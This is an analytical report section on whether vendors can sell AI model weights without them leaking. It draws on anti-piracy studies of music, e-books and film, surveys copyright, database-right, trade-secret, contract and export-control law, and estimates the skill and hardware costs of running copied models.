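Danaher, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*, compared iTunes sales in France with those in the UK, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium. French sales followed the same trend as the others until March 2009, then rose above it and stayed there until the data ended in May 2011. The average gain was 22% to 25%. It was about 30% in heavily pirated genres, such as rap, and 7% in less pirated ones, such as classical music and jazz. A larger gain in heavily pirated genres is what one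 would expect if the anti-piracy law caused the rise, although the genre estimates are much less certain than the overall figure.

The rise began while parliament was still debating the law, about 18 months before the agency sent its first warning. By the end of the study the agency had sent no third notices, and nobody had lost their internet connection. Publicity about the law seems to have been enough to change what people did, at least for a time. But digital sales made up only about 20% of French music sales in 2011. If CD sales did not change, a gain of 22% to 25% in digital sales comes to about 4% of the whole market. The four big record companies supplied the data, and the industry's international federation paid Danaher to present the results and write a non-technical version.

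Takedown notices can raise sales without any new law. Reimers (2016), in *Can Private Copyright Protection Be Effective?*, studied a private service that searched the internet for pirated copies of particular books. The data came from the e-book publisher RosettaBooks, according to Copyright and Technology's *New Research on Impact of Copyright Monitoring on E-Book Sales* (2016). E-book sales rose by more than 14% once the titles were protected. Most of the gain came from stopping casual copying rather than professional piracy, which suggests that removing the easiest copies to find brings back some readers who would pay.

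Governments have also shut down whole sites. In January 2012 the US Department of Justice closed Megaupload, where users stored files and shared links to them. It was one of the world's busiest websites and held 25 petabytes of data, much of it pirated film. *Gone in 60 Seconds* (Danaher and Smith, 2014) uses weekly figures from three Hollywood studios for digital sales and rentals in 12 countries. In December 2011 about 17% of Spanish internet users had visited Megaupload or its sister site, against fewer than 2% of Americans. If the shutdown raised legal sales, they should have risen more in countries like Spain, where more people had used the sites.

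After the shutdown, film purchases in a country rose by a further 2.5% to 3.3% for each extra percentage point of its internet users who had visited the sites. Danaher and Smith found no such pattern in the same weeks of the following year. They estimated that the shutdown raised the studios' digital revenue by 6.5% to 8.5% over the next 18 weeks. The gain was small in absolute terms, at about 53,000 to 66,000 extra purchases and rentals a week. The sites had received about 24 million visitors in those countries in the month before the closure, so this is at most one extra transaction a week for every 360 or so visitors, although the figures cover only three studios and their digital sales.

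Researchers from Munich and Copenhagen found a different effect in cinemas when they examined 1,344 films in 49 countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Megaupload Shutdown Impacted Box Office Sales*. Box-office revenue fell overall after Megaupload closed, though in some versions of the analysis the fall was not statistically significant. Revenue from blockbusters rose. A likely explanation is that people who watch a smaller film illegally recommend it to others, which fits Zhang's finding that free circulation helps little-known albums but not hits.

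The closure of the German pirate streaming site kino.to did much less for legal sellers. Police seized it in June 2011, when it had 79% of visits to such sites in Germany. *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) used records of every web page that 5,000 people in each of Germany, France, Italy and the UK visited that year. Germans' visits to pirate sites fell by only 4.5% relative to the other three countries. Even people who had used kino.to cut their visits by only about 27%, because they moved to other pirate sites. Aguiar and colleagues found little sign that Germans turned to legal video instead. Within six months, one existing rival and one new site, kinoX.to, each had about a third of the market, and 17 smaller sites shared the rest.

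Publicity made matters worse. German newspapers and blogs covered the raid heavily, and many articles named other pirate sites or said that viewers had nothing to fear from the law. People who read the coverage but had never used kino.to increased their visits to pirate sites by about 35%. In France, by contrast, publicity about HADOPI had apparently frightened people into buying music. Meta's notices about LLaMA carried the same risk as the German coverage, since each one drew attention to a file that was still available elsewhere.

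The two shutdowns may also have had different effects because rival sites reacted differently. Within days of Megaupload's closure, two of its competitors stopped letting users download files that others had uploaded, and many more sites followed. After kino.to closed, new sites opened. Danaher and Smith also had data on the studios' revenue, while Aguiar and colleagues could see only visits to legal sites. In 2011, Germany had no flat-rate service like Netflix for former pirates to join.

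Several of the gains seem to have been temporary. An earlier version of the kino.to study, *Online Copyright Enforcement, Consumer Behavior, and Market Structure* (2015), called the fall in piracy "significant but short-lived". Another study of HADOPI, summarised in Techdirt's *Hadopi Has Been Great For Big Artists And Labels*, found that the gain in sales shrank over time except for the biggest artists. Danaher and colleagues could not tell from their data whether the gain was shrinking, and 18 weeks is too short to settle the question for Megaupload.

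### Whether streaming did more

Locks and lawsuits did not stop the fall in record sales. Zhang cites industry figures showing that US sales fell from $14.6 billion in 1999 to $7.7 billion in 2009, a decade in which record companies sued file-sharing services and thousands of individuals. Worldwide revenue began to grow again in the mid-2010s, as paid streaming subscriptions became common. Subscribers could play almost any song immediately for a modest monthly fee, which was easier than finding a pirated copy.

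This sequence of events is only weak evidence that convenience did more than enforcement, because smartphones and fast mobile connections spread in the same years and would have changed how people listened anyway. Aguiar and colleagues speculate that cheaper and more widely available legal films would win over people who use pirate sites, but their German data come from a time when such offers were scarce. The sales studies support the narrower claim that some pirates will pay when the legal version is good and the free one becomes harder to find.

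Streaming also solved the industry's problem by ending the sale of copies. Subscribers never own the files and lose access to the whole library when they cancel. The services still encrypt what they send, but someone who can play millions of songs for one monthly fee has little reason to extract them. The equivalent for AI models is paid access to a model that runs on the vendor's machines. People who want to own the weights are trying to avoid that, so a vendor who sells copies cannot adopt the media industry's most successful solution. It can only imitate streaming's convenience, for instance with easy installation and regular updates.

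### Media and weights on five points

| | Songs, books, films and games | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| File size | A few megabytes for a song, several gigabytes for a film, over 100 gigabytes for some games | A few gigabytes for a model like Gemini Nano, 1.56 terabytes for Kimi K3 |
| What a person needs to use a copy | A phone or computer | A good computer for a small model; for the largest, a cluster of expensive chips or a host |
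| How fast the work loses value | Most games within months; some albums sell for decades | General models probably within a year or so; specialised ones perhaps more slowly |
| Number of buyers | Thousands to millions, mostly unknown to the seller | From one to many thousands, as the vendor chooses |
| Harm from one leak | Lost sales | Lost sales and, for some models, danger to other people |

Size protects a file for only a few years. Danaher and Smith note that film piracy lagged behind music piracy because films took so long to transfer, and that it spread once BitTorrent and faster connections arrived. In 2002 most people still had 56-kilobit modems, over which a 700-megabyte film took about 28 hours to download, and determined people did it anyway. Downloading Kimi K3's weights takes about 35 hours over a 100-megabit connection, so the largest models are about as awkward to download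 today as a film was then.

The hardware needed to use a copy is a stronger barrier. Biddle and colleagues' list of what a darknet needs includes a way to put copies in, a way to move them, storage, a search tool and devices to play them on. Everyone who wanted a song already had something to play it on, but few households can run the largest models, and someone who cannot use a file has less interest in copying it. This barrier does little to stop a host that runs the model for other people.

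General-purpose weights lose value quickly, as games do, so a lock that only delays copying could be worth paying for. Suppose a model's sales halve every six months, while a game's halve every three weeks. The model's lock would then have to hold for a year to protect the same share of sales as a game's lock does in six weeks. If free copies took a fifth of sales once the lock was broken, as Volckmann's figures imply for games, the vendor would lose 20% of its revenue if crackers broke the lock at release and 10% if it held for six months. Leaked copies could take a much larger share of sales for weights, since a host that sells access to a leaked model competes for business customers as well as hobbyists.

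A vendor of weights has more control over the number of buyers than over any other factor. A model company might survive on 20 customers, which a record company could not. Biddle and colleagues thought the darknet a smaller threat to goods sold to corporations, because corporations mostly try to obey the law and police their own networks. A vendor that sells to households loses both advantages and is in nearly the same position as a record company.

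The media evidence helps least in judging the harm from a leak. All these studies counted sales, and none measured harm to people outside the sale, because a pirated song does not endanger anyone. If a model is dangerous, enforcement is also weakest against the people it most needs to stop. Reimers found that takedowns work mainly on casual copiers, who give up when a free copy is hard to find. Someone who wants to use a model to attack others will keep looking and needs to find only one copy.

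## Whether the law forbids passing weights on, and whom it can reach

Record companies and film studios could sue file-sharers and send takedown notices because copyright plainly covered their songs and films. Copyright may not cover model weights, so a vendor also has to look to other kinds of law, which differ in whom they bind. Copyright binds everyone in a country, while a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Trade-secret law can reach someone who never dealt with the vendor, but only if that person knew, or had reason to know, that the information came from a theft or a broken promise.

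### Copyright and the missing author

Copyright protects works that have a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a US appeals court refused protection to a picture that the applicant said a computer had made on its own. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works*. The US Copyright Office takes a similar view of most pictures and text that people generate with prompts. It compares the prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, because the user describes the work but the machine determines how it is carried out.

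Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, extend this reasoning to weights. Engineers choose the training data and method, but the training program sets the billions of individual numbers, and nobody decides that one of them should be 0.20 rather than 0.21. Henderson and Lemley see a second obstacle in the rule that US copyright does not cover procedures and methods of operation. A weight matters only for its effect on the model's output, so it looks purely functional.

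The best reply is that weights resemble object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes. Copyright covers object code, although hardly anyone can read it and a program called a compiler produces it automatically. If software still has an author after an automatic step, perhaps weights do too. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates something a programmer wrote by hand, whereas training has no such text to translate. That seems right for a model trained on a broad sweep of the internet, but less decisive for a small specialised model whose makers recorded or drew all the training material themselves.

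A vendor could instead claim the weights as a compilation of its training data, since US law protects a creative selection of facts or texts. Henderson and Lemley doubt that taking everything on the public internet is creative, or that a model resembles its dataset closely enough to share the dataset's protection. A vendor could also train a model to memorise works it owns, so that every copy of the weights contained them. Henderson and Lemley expect companies to avoid this argument, because authors suing AI companies already claim that the models contain copies of their books.

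*Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) supports the authors' side of that dispute, treating the weights as a copy or derivative work of the protected works in the training data. On this view, the weights contain copyrighted material, but much of it belongs to other people, so the vendor might need their permission to sell the model.

Lawyers outside the US have similar doubts. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* suggests that high-level control of training might just be enough for authorship under EU law. The functional nature of weights is a bigger obstacle, because the EU's highest court does not recognise originality where technical function dictates the expression. The French law firm Dreyfus knows of no decision that grants copyright in a trained model as such. In India, The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* calls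 contract the last real line of defence.

Copyright may cover model weights in Britain. The 1988 copyright act treats whoever made the arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author, but a vendor would still have to show that weights are a kind of work the act covers, and the government has consulted on dropping this authorship rule. US law has no similar rule, according to lawyers at Sidley Austin in Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026). They consider weights unlikely to be copyrightable and report that no US decision had squarely established copyright in them by mid-2026.

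### The EU's database right

EU law has a separate database right that does not require a human author. It applies when the maker has invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting a database's contents, and it lets the maker stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of them. It lasts 15 years, and a substantial new investment can start a new term. The right would be nearly as good as copyright for a vendor of weights, because it binds strangers as well as customers.

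A database must be a collection of independent items that people can retrieve one by one. A program can fetch any single weight from a file, but nobody can learn anything useful from that number alone. The Wolters Kluwer writer notes that the EU court has stretched the definition to cover a topographical map, and thinks weights could fit too. Dreyfus argues that they don't, because a model is a web of learned relationships, not a store of accessible data.

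The investment must also go into collecting existing material, not creating it, as the EU court held in a case the British Horseracing Board brought against the bookmaker William Hill. Training appears to create the weights, so its cost would not count. The Wolters Kluwer writer replies that numbers exist already, and that training collects and organises information already in the data. This seems strained, since dates and horses also existed before the racing board drew up its lists, and the board still lost. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* nevertheless takes the database right to cover weights, including those of a fine-tuned model.

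Even if that view prevails, the right belongs only to makers based in the EU, so Mistral could claim it but OpenAI and Moonshot could not.

### Laws against breaking locks

The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 prohibits breaking a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, or supplying tools to do so. If weights are not copyrighted works, the act does not prohibit breaking encryption that protects only weights.

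The vendor could put some copyrighted software, such as the program that runs the model, behind the same lock, so that a buyer who broke the lock would also gain access to a protected work. US appeals courts disagree about whether that is enough to make breaking the lock illegal. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink*, a 2004 case about garage-door openers, the Federal Circuit required a reasonable link between the access and copyright infringement. The Ninth Circuit rejected that requirement in 2010 in *MDY v. Blizzard*, a case about a program that played *World of Warcraft* automatically. The vendor's chances would therefore depend partly on where it sued. The program would not give the vendor much of a claim against later users, because they could open the weights with a different one. Henderson and Lemley note that such programs are simple and interchangeable.

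The EU's equivalent law also protects locks on material covered by the database right, so a European vendor that persuaded a court that its weights qualify for that right would gain legal protection for its locks.

### Whether a secret survives sale to thousands

Trade-secret protection does not depend on who wrote the information. In the US, the information must be valuable because it isn't generally known, and its owner must take reasonable measures to keep it secret. The Sidley Austin lawyers and Dreyfus both treat trade-secret law as a main protection for weights. Numbers alone can qualify as trade secrets. In a Chinese case about industrial compressors, the Supreme People's Court ordered two companies and two of their founders to pay 166 million yuan, roughly $23 million, for taking a former employer's design data and software.

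A vendor can sell weights to many buyers and still keep them a trade secret, provided that every buyer has promised secrecy and the vendor makes a serious effort to hold them to it. A vendor could ask 20 companies to encrypt the file, limit which staff can open it and accept inspections. It would struggle to show comparable care with 100,000 households that had each clicked "I agree" and downloaded an unencrypted file. Henderson and Lemley stress that a trade secret claim over widely shared material depends on an enforceable contract requiring secrecy.

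Encryption makes the vendor's precautions look more reasonable, but trade-secret law permits reverse engineering, which means working out a secret by studying a lawfully acquired product. Someone who bought a sealed machine outright and extracted the weights could argue that they had only reverse-engineered it. A contract can forbid reverse engineering, but US courts are split on whether such terms are enforceable.

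A public leak can end trade-secret protection for the weights. The film industry's licensing body for DVD locks sued people who had posted a program for removing them. In 2004 a California appeals court lifted a court order against one of them, Andrew Bunner, because the program had spread so widely that it was probably no longer a secret. After a leak, the vendor keeps its claim against the leaker but may have none against people who download the file later. Given how fast LLaMA spread, the vendor would have to reach a judge within days.

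Criminal law helps more against theft than against sharing. Breaking into a buyer's computer is a federal crime in the US, whatever the legal status of the weights stored on it. A buyer who shares weights they lawfully received has not broken into a computer, and the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that the main hacking statute does not cover someone who merely misuses access they already have.

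### Douyin's case in Beijing

The nearest precedent for a claim over copied weights is a Chinese unfair competition case. In June 2020, Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, launched an effect that turned users' faces into manga characters in real time. The company had trained the underlying model on artists' hand-drawn pictures. Seven weeks later, Yiruike's app B612 launched a very similar effect, and Douyin sued for more than five million yuan.

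The Beijing Intellectual Property Court decided Yiruike's appeal on 31 March 2025. According to National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025), the judges found the two models nearly identical in structure and in the numbers inside their layers. Yiruike produced no evidence of substantial differences. The court upheld the judgment for Douyin under a general clause against unfair competition, not under copyright law.

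The court reasoned that Douyin had spent money and effort on drawings, computing and tuning, while Yiruike had avoided that expense and competed for the same users. The judges considered it highly probable that Yiruike had used Douyin's parameters directly, and put the burden of proving otherwise on Yiruike. China's highest court included the decision in a list of model cases in September 2025, according to China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025). Chinese courts use such lists to keep their rulings consistent.

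A vendor could use this ruling against a rival business that copied its model, even if the two had no contract. It would help much less against a hobbyist who posted the file for free, because the hobbyist doesn't compete with the vendor. American vendors have no obvious equivalent. Henderson and Lemley explain that federal copyright law overrides most state claims based on copying, including many unfair competition claims, even when the copied material has no copyright.

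### What a contract can do

A contract requires only an agreement, so it can bind a buyer even if copyright, trade secret and database law don't protect the weights. The vendor can make the buyer promise not to pass the weights on, to store them securely and to report a theft. US courts readily enforce online terms if customers had reasonable notice of them, which a vendor can easily give by requiring buyers to click to accept the terms before paying.

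The leading American case is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD spent more than $10 million compiling a database from over 3,000 telephone directories, which it sold cheaply to consumers and at a higher price to businesses. Matthew Zeidenberg, a graduate student, bought the consumer version, ignored the licence in the box and resold the listings online. Copyright did not protect the listings, but the appeals court enforced the licence anyway. A vendor who sold weights cheaply to households and at a higher price to companies would be in much the same position.

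Judge Easterbrook's opinion also explains that copyright applies against everyone, whereas a contract generally affects only its parties. Someone who found a copy of ProCD's disc in the street would owe nothing under its licence. Likewise, if a buyer posts weights on a public site, the licence still binds the buyer but not the people who download them, because they never agreed to it. Henderson and Lemley add that people often upload models again with the licence changed or missing. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found permissive open-source licences on 61.4% of 500 leading models, so someone who downloads a stolen model with such a licence attached has little reason to be suspicious.

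Courts in parts of the US may not follow *ProCD*, even in a claim against the buyer. Federal copyright law overrides equivalent state-law rights, and a contractual ban on copying a file that has no copyright looks very like a private copyright. When the lyrics site Genius sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms, the federal appeals court in New York held that copyright law overrode the claim. In 2024, a federal judge in California, William Alsup, dismissed a similar claim by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that collected public posts.

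Both cases involved free websites that anyone could visit. A weights vendor has a better argument because its customers pay, and US courts have been more willing to enforce promises involving payment. The number of customers may also matter, because Alsup distinguished terms that a company imposes on hundreds of millions of people from a deal that two sophisticated parties negotiate. That distinction favours a vendor with 20 negotiated contracts over one with 100,000 standard ones. A promise of confidentiality seems safer than a bare ban on copying, since trade-secret law has largely survived alongside copyright.

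As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its terms on how people use a model, so vendors have little experience to draw on. Some developers may have avoided suing because they train on other people's websites, and a ruling that standard online terms are fully enforceable could hurt them more than a few customers' breaches.

Standard contracts for installed AI products already contain the wording needed to ban passing copies on. Section 10 of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) covers software, packages and "data, and/or other works" that a customer installs on its own systems. The customer may not modify or redistribute them, and must delete every copy when the agreement ends. The section doesn't mention weights. "Data" could include them, but customers may use the material only with OpenAI's online services, which makes little sense for a model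 that runs by itself. The section seems to be meant for software that connects to those services. A copy of a model like the one at the US national laboratory would need separate terms, and a buyer who wants to own a model would not accept a duty to delete it.

The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, wrote a licence meant to give everything away. Michael Dolan, one of its executives, told TechTarget's *A legal minefield* (2026) that a weights file is basically data, with no copyrightable work in it. The licence, OpenMDW 1.1, released in May 2026, therefore grants copyright, patent, database and trade-secret rights together, so that users need not know which of them exist. Recipients lose these rights if they sue claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright. A vendor could instead reserve the same four rights, and use a similar clause to cancel the licence of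 a buyer who shares the weights. But cancelling rights that may not exist is a weak threat, so the vendor would mostly be relying on the buyer's promise not to share.

### Whether a buyer may resell a copy

People can usually resell books and records, because copyright owners lose control over a particular copy once they have sold it. In the US, software companies avoid this by licensing copies rather than selling them. Timothy Vernor bought used packages of Autodesk's design software and sold them on eBay. In *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that Autodesk had never sold those copies, because it called the deal a licence, sharply restricted transfers and limited how customers could use the software. Vernor lost even though he had never agreed to the licence, because copyright gave Autodesk a power over strangers that ProCD didn't have.

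The EU court decided differently in *UsedSoft v. Oracle* (2012), holding that someone who pays once for permanent use of a downloaded program has in effect bought it and may resell it, whatever the licence says. The reseller must make their own copy unusable, and the vendor may use technical means such as product keys to check this. If weights are computer programs, a European buyer could therefore legally pass on a permanent copy, as long as they kept none. The court has refused to extend this rule to e-books, and it is unsettled whether weights would be treated like programs or like e-books.

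Both rulings assume that copyright exists. Without it, only a contract or a duty of secrecy would bar a buyer from reselling or copying weights. European-style resale should worry a vendor less than sharing, because the number of copies stays the same if the first owner deletes theirs. But a vendor of plain files can't check that they did.

### Laws aimed at particular weights

A government can also ban a model because of what it does, regardless of who owns it. Realistic computer-made images of child abuse have been illegal in Britain since 1994, when Parliament extended an existing offence to "pseudo-photographs", according to Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 also covers the models. Making or adapting an AI system specifically to produce such images, or possessing, supplying or offering one, can bring up to five years in prison, according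 to Al-Ahed News' *IWF Warns* (2026), which draws on a report in The Guardian.

Unlike contract law, this offence can apply to someone in Britain who downloads the file from a stranger. But it covers only systems made or adapted for one purpose, so it doesn't help the vendor of an ordinary image model. A legislature that wanted to ban possession of a dangerous general model would need a different test, because such a model may do mostly harmless work and users can change what it can do by training it further.

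US export controls used to cover model weights expressly. A rule issued in January 2025 restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models but did not cover models whose weights were freely available, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. The government never enforced the rule, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed it on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the specific control on model weights has gone.

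The June 2026 order against two of Anthropic's models showed that the Commerce Department can still act against a single company. It required a licence for use by any foreign person, even one of Anthropic's own employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this unprecedented. The department had never treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and it had advised that using cloud software remotely was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

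As of December 2026, no US export control targets model weights as a class, although vendors must still obey ordinary sanctions. If a model alarmed officials, they could send its vendor a letter like the one Anthropic received at short notice, but this would do little about copies already sold.

### Four people a vendor might pursue

| Target | Contract | Trade secrets | Copyright, if weights have any | Main practical limit |
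|---|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer who leaked | Strongest ground | Yes, if the buyer promised secrecy | Yes | Proof, and the buyer's savings |
| A website storing the file | None | Weak in the US | Takedown notice | Copies elsewhere |
| A host running the model | Only if the host agreed to terms | Yes, if it had reason to know and the secret survives | Yes | The host may be abroad |
| An anonymous downloader abroad | None | Probably none after a public leak | Under local law | Finding the person |

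The vendor can sue the buyer on almost any legal ground, but must first prove whose copy leaked, which is hard unless the copies differ. If a thief took the file, the buyer is liable only if the contract included a duty to protect it. Even if the vendor clearly wins, it may recover little. If a leak costs the vendor $1 million and the buyer has $40,000, the vendor recovers at most 4% of its loss before paying its lawyers.

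Websites are the easiest target at first. Under the DMCA, a site can avoid liability for its users' uploads by promptly removing files when a copyright owner complains. Most sites comply without asking whether the copyright is valid. But if the uploader formally objects, the site can restore the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues. To keep the file down, the vendor then has to ask a court to recognise copyright in weights, and a defeat would weaken its later notices. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta gave up sending notices about LLaMA as copies spread and people began to contest the notices. A vendor relying on trade secrets is in a weaker position because US law shields websites from many claims over what users post, and at least one federal court has applied that shield to a federal trade-secret claim.

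The vendor's best prospect of a worthwhile lawsuit is against a host, because a host can pay damages and a business that rents out an expensive model without a licence will find it hard to plead ignorance. In China, the Douyin ruling gives the vendor a claim based on competition alone. In the US, the vendor would probably rely on trade secret law and would have to sue before the file spread so widely that it was no longer secret.

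Moonshot would find it harder to take legal action against the hosts of Kimi K3, because it published the weights and so can't claim them as a trade secret. If copyright doesn't cover the weights either, its demand for a share of revenue binds only hosts that accepted the licence. Large cloud companies may pay anyway, to avoid a lawsuit or to get early access to the next model.

The law can do least about an anonymous downloader in another country. That person has no contract with the vendor and may have obtained the weights after they stopped being a trade secret. US copyright law generally does not cover copying done entirely abroad, so the vendor would need a right under local law and a local court willing to enforce it. Identifying the person would also cost far more than the price of one copy. A vendor can ignore such a downloader if it is worried only about lost sales, but not if its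 model is dangerous.

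## The skill and hardware needed to use a copied model

The law can hardly reach an anonymous downloader abroad, but that person gains nothing from the weights without a way to run them. One person needs the skill to get a usable copy out of a buyer's machine, and everyone who receives that copy needs the skill to get it working.

### Getting a copy out

The skill needed to copy a model depends on how the vendor delivered it. Copying an unencrypted file takes no more skill than copying a photo. Breaking an encrypted file may take an expert, but once one expert has done it, others can share the decrypted copy, as with songs and films.

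Suppose one buyer in 10,000 could break the lock, and one in 100 of those would publish the result. Each buyer would then have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a leak, and with 100,000 buyers the chance of at least one leak would be about 10%. But the share of skilled buyers who would publish may be higher than one in 100, because people who enjoy breaking locks often enjoy showing that they have done it. If half of the skilled buyers would publish, the chance of a leak rises to over 99%.

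### Running a copy

The skill needed to run a copy used to be a more serious barrier, because every user had to have it. The skill required has fallen a long way since LLaMA leaked in March 2023. Georgi Gerganov wrote in *Inference of Facebook's LLaMA model in pure C/C++*, the first description of his program llama.cpp, that it was "hacked in an evening" and that he had no idea whether it worked correctly. At first, users had to compile the program themselves and type a line of options to run it, and the quantised models ran only on Apple's chips.

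Even so, in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (2023), the programmer Simon Willison described running the smallest LLaMA on a laptop within a day of the program's release. Quantising had shrunk the model to 4 GB. Two days later someone ran it on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobby computer, at ten seconds per token (a word or piece of a word), and the next day someone else ran it on a phone.

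In 2026 a beginner can install LM Studio, a desktop program that downloads models and runs them in a chat window. llama.cpp users can download and start a model with one command. AI agents can take over some of the remaining work. In August 2026 Willison had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 compare two ways of running a free model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and one was 72% faster (*Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*). An agent that can do this can presumably also install the software for someone who has never opened a command line.

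Very large models still take more effort because they have to run across several machines. One team wrote the guide *Tensor-Parallel Serving Across Two Mac Studios (MLX + JACCL / Thunderbolt 5)* after a set-up that took "many hours and several reboots". It lists every problem they met and marks where readers should put the names of their own machines. Readers can therefore avoid most of the trouble, so a few people's skill helps many others run even these models.

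### How large a model is and what can hold it

Hardware is harder to share than instructions. The size of a model's file follows from a simple formula:

size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 27 billion weights (also called parameters) takes up 13.5 GB at 4 bits per weight. Real 4-bit files are somewhat larger because they keep some weights at higher precision. In *Qwen3.6-27B*, Willison (2026) tried a 16.8 GB version of Alibaba's model of the same name, which averages about five bits per weight. The full-precision download is 55.6 GB.

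Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so the formula gives 1.4 TB at 4 bits per weight. The released file is 1.56 TB because Moonshot left parts of the model at 16 bits, according to the chip maker AMD (2026).

Storing the file is cheap, but running the model quickly requires enough fast memory to hold all of it plus the conversation. The machine also has to read that memory quickly. A dense model uses every weight for every token, so producing 30 tokens a second from a 17 GB file means reading about 500 GB a second. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides most of each layer into blocks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. It uses 16 of 896, so each token involves about 103 billion weights. The next token may use any of the other experts, so all of them have to stay in memory.

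| Model | File size | Machine that can run it | Cost in late 2026 | Tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B, quantised | 17 GB | Mac Studio with 36 GB of memory | $2,499 | 15 to 30 on comparable machines |
| Muse Spark Open, quantised | 493 GB | Two Mac Studios with 512 GB each | About $44,600 | No figure published |
| Kimi K3, quantised further | 817 GB | Four Mac Studios with 512 GB each | About $89,200 | 14.7 on the previous generation |
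| Kimi K3 as released | 1.56 TB | Server with eight AMD MI355X chips | $12 to $17 an hour to rent | 50, while serving many users |

Appleosophy's *Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM now available; starts at $22,299* (2026) gives the price of the cheapest Mac Studio, Apple's compact desktop computer. TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* reports that, according to Apple's own engineers, Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model from Meta with 816 billion weights, does not fit on one machine. Alex Ziskind, a hardware enthusiast, owned the K3 cluster. MindStudio's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally on a 4-Mac Studio Cluster* reports that the cluster took about four hours to build a web application that a cloud service using other models finished in about 15 minutes. AMD loaded the released version of K3 on a single server. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on MI355X* (2026) gives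 the rental prices and speed.

Even the small model is slow by the standards of online services. Willison got 15 to 30 tokens a second from it, compared with 74 for GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's API. At its default setting, the model took 21 minutes to draw a pelican on a bicycle, because it produced more than 22,000 tokens of reasoning first. With reasoning switched off, it drew a worse pelican in just over two minutes.

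People with less memory can keep most of a mixture-of-experts model on disk and load only the experts that each token needs. In March 2026 enthusiasts ran Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion weights, this way on a laptop with 96 GB of memory (Willison, 2026). By the summer a program called WASTE could run the full Kimi K3 on a laptop with 64 GB. Its makers announced it in a discussion on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page for the model. One reader was wary of day-old software and had a 27-billion-weight model check the code for malware before trusting it.

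WASTE produces about a third of a token per second, so a 1,000-token answer takes around 50 minutes. If K3 used as many reasoning tokens as Willison's small model did on the pelican, a single reply would take more than 21 hours. That is too slow for ordinary work, but it may be good enough for someone who wants a few answers that no online service will give and is willing to wait.

### The memory shortage

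AI data centres have bought so much memory that home computers have become much more expensive. In 2025 Apple sold a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory for $9,499, so four of them cost about $38,000. The new model costs $22,299, so a similar cluster now costs more than twice as much. TechRadar calculates that upgrading from 96 GB to 512 GB cost about $9.62 per added gigabyte in 2025 and costs $37.26 now.

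Smaller machines have also become more expensive. NVIDIA raised the price of the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI work, from $3,999 to $4,699 because of memory supply, according to its *2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement* (2026). TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reports that graphics card prices rose 35% in three months. The RTX 5090, a gaming card that can hold a quantised 27-billion-weight model, now costs $5,000 or more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. Large buyers may also pay more. Bloomberg's sources expect the price of Nvidia's AI servers to rise by more than 15% in many cases early next year, according to Channel Insider's *Nvidia AI Server Prices Reportedly Set to Rise More Than 15%* (2026).

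*Think PC prices are bad now?* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the market research firm IDC does not expect the shortage to ease until late 2028. Until then, fewer households will be able to afford a computer that can run a leaked model, but sellers will also lose customers, because a purchased model needs the same hardware. The shortage also won't stop people who already own a suitable computer, since they can run a copied model at no extra cost.

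### Who can use a leaked model

The darknet argument applies almost unchanged to a 17 GB model, which can spread much as a song does. The model is about the size of a high-quality film, downloads in a little over two minutes on a gigabit connection and fits on a cheap memory stick. Many people already own a computer that can run it, or a somewhat smaller version, and installing it takes no special skill.

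A leaked model the size of Kimi K3 is useful mainly to hosts and organisations. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, built its own model by training K3 further, according to Fortune (2026). It announced the model publicly, as companies seeking customers usually do. A company that built its product on a stolen model would have to hide the model's origin, and its employees would know. A host that sells to the public has to advertise, so a vendor can find it and decide whether to sue.

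Private use inside an organisation is harder to see, because a firm that runs a leaked model only for its own staff may show no outward sign of it. Moonshot does not try to control this kind of use even for K3. The Indian Express reports that K3's licence exempts companies that use the model internally and don't make its output available to others.

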